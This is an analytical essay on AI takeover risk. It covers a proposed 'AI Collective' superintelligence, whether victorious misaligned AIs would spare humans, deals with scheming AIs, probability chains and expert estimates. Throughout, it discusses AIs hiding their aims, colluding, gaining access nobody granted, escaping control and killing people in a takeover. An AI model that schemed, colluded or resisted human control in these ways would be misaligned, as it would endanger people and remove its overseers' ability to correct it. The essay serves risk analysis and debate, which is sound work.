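*The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes a superintelligence that developers could build with something like current techniques and that probably wouldn't kill everyone. (IABIED stands for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.) An employee of the European AI Office wrote the post in a personal capacity. His example is a multi-model system he calls an AI Collective.

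He first imagines that scientists could copy the brain of a clever, decent friend of his into a computer and run billions of copies at 100 times human speed. The copies might make centuries of scientific progress within years and would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability. He thinks they probably wouldn't kill everyone, since most people wouldn't commit mass murder just because there were many copies of themselves.

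Nobody can copy a brain like this, so the author replaces the friend with an AI. He thinks that with several years of ordinary work, developers may be able to train a model about as clever, cooperative and decent as the friend. A single copy running at human speed couldn't take over the world, so developers could safely test it, find its faults and retrain it. They would then run billions of copies at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would fit MIRI's definition of superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

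As precautions, the author suggests that each copy stop after 20 years of its own experience and that most copies have less than one year. At 100 times human speed, a copy would reach 20 years of experience in 73 days, and most copies would be less than four days old. Newer copies would watch older ones for signs of drifting values. Copies would also use slightly different filters, so that one harmful text would be less likely to corrupt them all.

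The step from one decent copy to a decent collective is the most doubtful. One commenter points out that AI models left to talk to each other for a long time often drift into bizarre conversations about spirals and the void. The author replies that fresh copies could join regularly, read only the latest messages, and replace older copies that had drifted. Another commenter answers that a text that corrupted one fresh copy would probably corrupt the next. The July agents' silence gives the sceptics some support, but nobody had told those agents to police each other, so the precautions remain largely untested.

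A different objection is that the collective might split into factions. Its members could take different sides in human political disputes, or some could make more copies of themselves and gradually change their aims. If they fought, people could die even if no faction intended it. Restarting the copies often might prevent a split, but it would make the collective less effective, and a rival that skipped the restarts might win.

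Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks three separate claims support the book's conclusion: no plan for aligning superintelligence works even on paper, a good plan would probably fail the first time, and companies racing each other wouldn't follow it carefully. The AI Collective mainly addresses the first two. Its author accepts this and agrees that following his plan would be "deeply irresponsible". He argues only that it isn't more than 90% likely to fail, roughly the confidence he finds in the book.

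Others find the exercise pedantic. One commenter says that if someone warned that launching most of a country's nuclear weapons would kill a billion people, it would be silly to reply that the country could fire them all into the ocean. This comparison is a good answer if the book is predicting what companies will do. The author expects companies to move on to faster and more unified minds instead of waiting for a carefully governed collective.

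But the post leaves open whether building superintelligence safely is nearly impossible with today's knowledge, or nearly impossible only for a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals. In the second case, an agreement to slow down could help a great deal even without a scientific breakthrough. Another commenter puts the chance that everyone dies at about 75% if a random company builds superintelligence under intense time pressure, and at about 25% if a careful international project does it. These are personal guesses, but anyone who accepts even roughly this difference can't treat building superintelligence as the end of the game.

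The post answers the fear of losing control less well. The author would want the collective to protect people and let them decide what to do with the world. But a collective militarily stronger than all of humanity could presumably refuse, and people would have no way to force it to comply, even if it never harmed anyone.

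## Whether the winners would keep humans or kill them

If AI systems took control and nobody could make them give it up, people's survival would depend on the systems' goals and on what they would have to sacrifice to keep people alive. Some researchers think everyone would almost certainly die, while others put the chance well below half. Much of the disagreement is about how an AI would treat people if its goals gave them little or no weight.

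### Why AIs might kill people

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still have uses for their surroundings. Plants, animals and human bodies contain energy, and so does the Sun. If the AI enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Space holds vastly more energy than Earth does, but Soares points out that the AI could harvest both, as long as harvesting Earth yielded more energy than it used up.

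People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares expects an AI to find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor them forever. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If so, the risk of a rival would be a strong reason to kill people only while the AI's hold on power was insecure.

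Earth could become unliveable long before anything enclosed the Sun. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible cause of death, and waste heat alone could be enough. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines released another 120,000 terawatts, for example from fusion reactors, the planet would have to shed twice as much heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would rise by about 19%, taking the average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C. An industry that started at today's 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than 13 years.

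*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower version in which nobody means to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. People protest, but they are a minority with little money and few votes, and most of them starve. The story is not a forecast, but it shows how ordinary economic decisions could kill people who no longer had the power to change them.

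AIs might also kill people to win. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people, because those systems would find it harder to secure control without killing. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. However, an AI that still needed human allies might have reason to limit the deaths. Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would want people dead for its own sake.

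### What it would cost to spare them

A common argument for optimism is that the Solar System is so large that AIs would not need Earth. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. An AI would give up that share of the energy if it left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but would pay only if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of an AI and Earth's sunlight.

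Commenters objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. Another replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that humanity would be only one of many possible recipients. In the future this commenter imagines, every earlier generation of AI models would want a planet too. But people would be asking to keep something they already had, which seems a more modest request than asking for a gift. That difference would matter to an AI with some respect for existing claims, but not to the indifferent AI Yudkowsky has in mind. His narrow point therefore stands, because needing only a small share of the AI's resources doesn't help people unless something makes the AI willing to spare it.

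Keeping humans alive could take even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes far more energy, but an AI could probably keep people alive in shelters with far fewer resources than it would need to preserve the oceans and forests, so people might survive even if Earth as they know it were destroyed.

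Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying it. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later will reach fewer of them. He thinks the delay to its industrial growth would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. If it instead scanned people's brains and ran them as software, it might lose only a trillionth.

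### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano argues that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for it could be enough. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects AI systems to have messy values too, and thinks nobody can be confident that they would care nothing for the civilisation that made them. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, rather than 99%.

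Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also warns that the AI might care about something that only resembles people. Humans who wanted to protect nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Similarly, an AI might replace people with an improved version, which Soares would count as killing them.

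A commenter suggested that humans might survive even if the AI felt no affection for them. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, as a person might leave an anthill alone without wanting to create more ants. This is plausible, but a takeover would violate many of those boundaries, and the AI's respect for them would have to persist afterward.

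An AI could also care slightly about people and still be unwilling to give up a small share of the universe for them. A comment on Greenblatt's notes describes a hypothetical AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. It would therefore spare everyone if that meant giving up one solar system. But a billionth of the reachable universe could easily include a whole galaxy, and ours has more than 100 billion stars. The same AI would let everyone die rather than give up that many.

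Christiano's argument is much stronger for an AI with diminishing returns, for which the billionth galaxy is worth far less than the first. Human societies have diminishing returns, which is partly why they support so many minor causes. We don't know whether AI systems would have them too, and the answer may matter as much as whether they care about people at all.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care strongly about people. He says the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025). He thinks most AIs with a maternal instinct would not want to lose it. But a mother's concern for her child evolved over a long time, and no one knows how to build a reliable equivalent. Some commenters also fear that an AI with strong but distorted concern for people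 might keep them alive in conditions worse than death.

### Payment from distant parties

An indifferent AI might spare people if someone else, such as aliens it meets later, would pay for them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to keeping an inherited work of art you don't like because it costs only a dollar a year to store and a collector might one day pay much more for it. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think most people have this in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them.

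Some researchers think an AI could trade with parties it can never contact, by working out what they would do and expecting them to reason about the AI in the same way. They call this acausal trade. For example, humans who kept control in some other part of reality could run simulations in which AIs believe they have won, and reward those that spare people. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare people in case it would be rewarded. Christiano thinks arguments of this kind are quite strong when the AI would give up very little by sparing people. Soares says one version has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

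Nobody can test whether aliens or distant humans would reward an AI for sparing people, or whether an AI would find the reasoning convincing. Those aliens or humans might also prefer to use their resources for something else. These arguments are reasons not to be certain that everyone would die, but they are a poor basis for planning.

### Why trade might not protect people

People could be useful to the winners for a while, because the machines would still need human workers. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton's remark from 2023 that AI might keep us around "to keep the power stations running, but after that, maybe not". Some people hope that trade would protect humans even after machines could do every job better. They rely on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns:

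| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Instead, Freedonia could make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia could trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country would still have 30 of both, but Freedonia would work 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain because Freedonia's advantage is larger for buns than for hot dogs.

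The example assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. Suppose a person's work is worth 2 units a day to an AI, and the land and energy that sustain the person would yield 50 units a day if the AI used them itself. The AI does better by buying the person's work than by ignoring it. But if it gets rid of the person and takes the land and energy, it gains 50 units a day and loses 2, which leaves it 48 units better off. Horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but that work was often worth less than their hay. Many of the horses alive today are kept because people like them.

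Property rights could change the result. If the person owns the land and the AI respects that, the AI has to rent it. The owner could charge almost 50 units a day, and would become richer as machines became more productive. But this would help only people who owned something the AIs would pay for. Everyone else would have to live on wages of 2 units or less, on charity, or on taxes that the AIs agreed to pay.

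AIs might uphold property rights because their own possessions depended on the same laws, but they could also agree on laws that protected only AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes the reverse problem, in which people might take an AI's property without worrying that their own would be next. Even fair laws might not work between parties with such unequal abilities. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks how we would protect dogs' property rights when nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a sale.

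If the law doesn't protect people, the rent they can charge depends on how much trouble they can cause an AI that seizes their land. Let r be the daily rent, and let F be what the AI would lose per day by seizing the land, including damage, delay and the risk of failure. The AI earns 50 − r by renting and 50 − F by seizing, so it will rent only if r is less than F. Suppose a person needs 1 unit a day to live. If F is 5, the two sides can agree on a rent that keeps the person alive, but if F is 0.5, any rent the AI would accept is too low to live on.

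The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that force would not always be the better choice for an AI, because war harms even the winner and people might fight back with AI systems they still controlled. These are good reasons for a system to trade with people while it is still vulnerable. Once it has won decisively, it may have almost nothing to lose by using force. People would then need either some remaining threat, such as weapons that could survive an attack, or an AI that preferred not to use force.

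### Promises made before a takeover

While people still had something to offer, they could also try to make deals with misaligned AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop stronger ones. A "schemer" is an AI that hides its aims while it waits for an opportunity. An early schemer might accept a deal because later AIs' aims could conflict with its own as well as with people's. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, who argues that it doesn't matter whether the AIs have inner experiences as long as they respond to incentives.

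The less an AI trusts people to keep a deal, the more they would have to offer it. Suppose an early AI thinks it has a 2% chance of taking over, and people offer it a share of the future's resources if it cooperates. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and is sure people will keep their promise, any share above 2% is enough. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will, they have to offer more than 20%.

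The AI would have several reasons to doubt the offer. A company can't promise resources on behalf of all humanity. An AI has no legal right to keep what it receives, so people could put money in an account for it and take it back once they had its help. People also control much of what an AI sees and believes, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, and the offer could be another test. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests avoiding some of these problems with quick payments that the AI can verify and people can't reverse.

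People would also doubt an AI's promise not to take over, because they couldn't check it until it was too late. A promise to spare people after a takeover would be even weaker, because nobody could punish the AI for breaking it. If an AI instead revealed evidence of sabotage by its other copies, people could check at once whether the evidence was real. Deals therefore look much more useful for preventing a takeover than for surviving one.

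An AI might still keep its word to protect its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that other superintelligences, including alien ones, would be more cautious about dealing with an AI that had killed its creators. Sparing people would be an easy way to show that it could be trusted. Another commenter replied that other AIs might see humans as a "type of rocks", too weak to count as partners. The reputation argument seems stronger if the AI had made a promise to humans, since other AIs could take a broken promise as evidence that it might also break its promises to them.

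### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he reached these numbers. He counts drastically changing people without their informed consent as death, but not scanning their brains and running them as software if they agree to it. By extinction he means that the takeover kills every human within 300 years.

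He first estimates the risk from industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would pay them. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial growth. He raises this slightly because the motive might be strong, or the AIs might not want to grow quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

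| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or drastically change people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The average in the bottom row combines two groups of outcomes. The 25% of cases that end in extinction contribute 25 percentage points. In the other 75%, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

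Greenblatt's result depends mostly on his 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about people. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, and most of that came from possible trade with aliens. With 12% instead of 85%, the chance that people are safe from industry falls from about 70% to about 10%. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every step and still disagree about whether most of humanity would live. No experiment on today's models can settle what an AI would want after winning, so Greenblatt's figures are best treated as one informed person's opinion.

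### If the winners disagree

In a multi-model system, what happens to people might depend on a settlement between groups of AIs. Suppose ten groups share control, and each has a 10% chance of caring whether people survive. If these chances are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one group cares. If a human reserve required a billionth of the world's resources, a group with 1% of those resources would have ten million times what it needed to maintain one. But if all ten groups are copies of one model with the same values, the chance that any of them cares is only 10%.

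The other groups would also have to leave the reserve alone. They might trade it for something they wanted, or divide everything up without considering people. One commenter on Soares's post compares them to colonial powers, which often fought each other but still took land from the people who lived there. Rivals could also hold people hostage to pressure a group that cared about them.

Competing AIs could lose much more by sparing people than a single ruler would. A single ruler would lose almost nothing by delaying for a month. But if two equally strong AIs were doubling their industry every month and one paused for a month to protect people, it would end up with half as much industry as its rival, or a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead could bring one side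 a much larger share of everything.

Highly capable AIs would have good reasons to avoid such a conflict, but they might fail. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs each commit their successors to demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each commits before it can verify what the other has done, so the successors are bound to demands totaling 120%. Critch and Tsimerman imagine armies of drones with fixed retaliation rules, under which each attack triggers a larger one. The drones keep fighting even as the people they were defending die.

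Disagreement among the winners could help or harm people, depending on how they settle it. One group that cares about people may be enough to save them if the winners bargain peacefully, but a war may kill them even if only one group doesn't care.

### Survival without power

Bales distinguishes three ways people could survive but still lose power. Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, perhaps because they lack food, shelter or contact with others. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer has a say in how civilisation develops, though people could still be healthy, free and happy from day to day.

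How far AIs would go depends on their goals. Bales thinks systems with limited goals would have little reason to control all of civilisation. Radical disempowerment is more likely if the AIs' goals cover long periods and vast scales, and if they always benefit from having more. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

His clearest example of disenfranchisement is a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and AIs control the rest of the galaxy. Soares thinks the difference between such survival and extinction matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die. If so, anyone who warns that everyone will die should mean it literally, not as shorthand for losing the rest of the universe. Greenblatt agrees that the future would probably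 be much worse even if people survived, but doesn't think his lower estimate of deaths should change what people do now to prevent a takeover.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe counts AIs as part of humanity, so whether this future would be one depends partly on what the AIs did with the rest of the galaxy. Bales adds that if the AIs mattered morally, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence once they existed, since they could greatly outnumber people. That would not be a reason to create them.

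## How likely the whole chain is

Two people can agree about most steps of the takeover argument and still disagree widely about how likely it is that all of them will happen. Philosophers have combined the steps in two ways, either by listing everything that has to happen for a catastrophe or by listing everything that could prevent one.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation in his report on power-seeking AI. He asked how likely it was that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened:

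| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
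| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result was about 5%, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the table's numbers can shift the total that much. Raising every number by ten percentage points (with the last one capped at 100%) would bring the total to about 13%, and lowering every number by ten points would bring it below 2%.

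The first two numbers also look too low now, given how fast AI has improved and how much companies spend on it. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10% for the whole chain.

Carlsmith has no separate step for models acting together. His misaligned systems might cooperate or seek power individually, so his total probability covers more than the multi-model scenario. A takeover by cooperating models is one kind of AI takeover, so it can't be more likely than AI takeover overall.

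### Counting the safeguards

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turned the question round in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They asked why people might survive, and found four possible reasons:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- People ban the research that would make it that powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
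- People can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

A catastrophe requires all four of these to fail. If each has an even chance of failing once those before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each of those chances is 90%, the chance of catastrophe is about 66%.

This is mathematically the same calculation as Carlsmith's, because "oversight fails" is another step on the way to catastrophe. But listing steps and listing safeguards encourage different answers. Few people like to say they are 98% sure of anything, so a long list of steps tends to produce a low total. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%. A list of safeguards is usually short, and each one has to do something difficult, such as catch every dangerous system for as long as such systems exist, so it is easy to believe that it will fail.

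The totals also depend on how many safeguards are listed. Adding a fifth, such as defences that can still stop an attack after oversight has failed, would lower the 6% to 3% if it also had an even chance of failing. Giving every item an even chance therefore isn't a neutral starting point.

### The dispute over multiplying

Yudkowsky illustrates a common mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which came to roughly 2% overall. Trump won. That alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because unlikely things do happen. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher.

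The same applies to safeguards against AI. Suppose we think making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and the chance that all four fail is about 33%. Multiplying the four 50% chances gives only 6%, which is too low because once one safeguard has failed, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that the next one fails rises to 82%.

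Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle, because his probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. But people may not be able to imagine a world in which four steps have already happened and then judge the fifth.

People also often make the opposite mistake of finding a story more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Splitting the takeover story into steps is a good way to correct this, and it helps people find which probability they disagree about. Finding that disagreement seems a more trustworthy use of the steps than calculating a total.

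### What experts estimate

Most published estimates are direct judgements rather than calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each step. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the estimate that drew the most attention in September 2026, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares it with two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

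Axios lists other estimates. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Hinton at 10% to 20%, Musk at around 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Surveys are a better guide to what the field thinks than these people, whom journalists wanted to quote. The most cited survey covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

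| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| Specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts on misaligned AI | Late 2025 | A catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030, if nobody adds safeguards | Mean about 17% |
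| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving | Reported in 2026 | Extinction, with no date | About 50% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. Their low estimate is a reason to doubt the specialists, who may have chosen their field because they were already worried. But the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

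The experts on misaligned AI took part in a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons, and can then revise their estimates. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks they knew about.

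The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. A "catastrophe" could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

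The 24 risks included multi-agent risks, which covered collusion, conflict and failures that spread from one system to another. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that the experts rated most severe or the five that most often worried them. The most common worry was attacks with AI-enabled weapons or software, which 26.8% of experts chose among their top three.

This is weak evidence against giving the multi-model argument a special place. The last round closed eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks", so a swarm that broke into a power grid might have been counted under cyberattacks. Another was less worried about the first AGI suddenly improving itself than about many coordinated systems moving faster than people could follow.

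More recent surveys provide little evidence about probabilities. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want that while thinking extinction very unlikely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

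*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking language models the 2023 survey question. Because the models learned from what people have written about AI risk, their answer is more a reflection of that writing than an independent opinion.

### What the numbers can support

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance of AI extinction, because nobody has records of similar cases or physics to base them on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many similar houses, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics.

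The answers also change with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, a different group of researchers estimated the chance that people would go extinct or lose power specifically because they could not control AI. The median was 10%, twice the 5% median for AI causing those outcomes in any way. The narrower event is part of the broader one, so it can't be more likely. The difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys therefore means very little.

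Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey.

Estimates are also hard to compare when they are for different outcomes. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. On that assumption, Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction by takeover implies a 40% chance of takeover, though he may think takeovers are deadlier than that. Someone comparing his 10% with Carlsmith's could easily conclude that they agree, even though the two figures are for different outcomes.

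Many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. We can't conclude from these estimates that the true chance is 5% or 20%, but the lack of a reliable number doesn't make it zero. We would not board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 5% chance of crashing, even if none of them could explain exactly where the 5% came from, though we might want to know why the other half disagreed.

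### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Once a model has new abilities, people still have to build useful products with them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

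They expect this slowness to protect people, because a hospital or an army will not hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself on less important ones. Even without solving alignment, people can also limit a system's access, audit it and keep the power to overrule it. They think even a very capable system gains power only if people let it have some.

This describes hospitals well but fits AI companies less well, because the people who build a new model can start using it the same week, and cheap copies can do research without anyone redesigning a factory. The July agents also gained access that nobody had decided to give them. Good behaviour on unimportant work may not last when more is at stake.

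In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the team behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that if companies built and deployed a sufficiently strong form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They mainly disagreed about whether companies were likely to do so that soon. Much of the objection is therefore a forecast about step 1, and progress since the article has made it harder to argue that strong AGI will arrive slowly. The case for slow adoption outside the AI companies is still fairly strong.

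### Whether evidence could refute the argument

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, accused Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 of telling "unfalsifiable stories of doom". Believers can treat a model's misbehavior as confirmation, and they can say that a well-behaved model is too weak to be dangerous or is pretending. Human extinction would confirm the theory, but nobody would be left to record this.

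This complaint is partly fair. Anyone who became more worried after the attack on Hugging Face should have been ready to become less worried if the agents had refused to take part. But the two changes needn't be the same size. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model misbehaves in 10% of tests and a safe one in 2%. If the model misbehaves in a test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 56%. If it behaves well, the chance falls only to about 19%. We should therefore take very little reassurance from one clean test, but a good deal from a long series of varied ones.

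Evidence could also count against most of the steps individually. Step 1 would look much weaker if AI stopped improving for several years. Step 2 would look weaker if agents from rival companies had good opportunities to collude but reliably reported each other instead. Researchers could weaken the case for step 4 by showing that ordinary security teams using AI can stop the best attacking agents on realistic networks.

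The hard part of the argument to test is how an AI system would behave once it could overpower humans. This gives both sides a reason to be less confident, because the claim that a powerful system would behave well is just as hard to check.

### Whether company leaders gain from alarm

A company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules could hurt small competitors more than large companies, and a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that several AI chief executives suddenly began calling for a slowdown after Coxon resigned, and that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

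These motives are a good reason to give the leaders' words less weight, because an honest executive and a cynical one might publish the same warning. Reassurances should get the same treatment, since a company that calls its product safe is also trying to sell it. But the leaders' motives can't explain why people with little to gain hold similar views about the risks. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about them, and Coxon gave up shares.

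In July 2026, before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

With so many signatures, the statement is less likely to be a marketing trick by a few executives. But many signatories probably own shares in their companies, and they asked only for the means to slow down, so signing didn't commit anyone to stop work.

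Companies' motives don't settle whether the argument is right. The July transcripts and the security test results would be the same whatever executives said. Motives matter most where outsiders have to take a company's word, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

### Whether misuse is the greater danger

Franzen, who fears misuse more than takeover, thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with other powerful AI systems on their side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the media often report criticism of the focus on extinction, but few academics have developed that criticism systematically.

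Franzen's main fear, that people will misuse AI, is well founded. People already use AI for crime and war, while nobody has seen an AI try to take over the world. The Delphi experts' list of worries also supports him. His reasons for dismissing the danger of an AI takeover are weaker. An intelligent AI may not care about people, as the orthogonality thesis holds, and friendly AI systems would help only if they didn't join the attackers or fail at the same moment.

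The comparison also doesn't show how large the smaller danger is. If misuse had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and takeover had a 5% chance, takeover would still be one of the greatest dangers people have ever faced.

War and loss of control are hard to separate in practice. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would make both more likely, because each side would have reasons to cut corners on safety and automate its weapons. A government that built a vast army of AI agents to defeat its enemies would also have built much of what a takeover would require.

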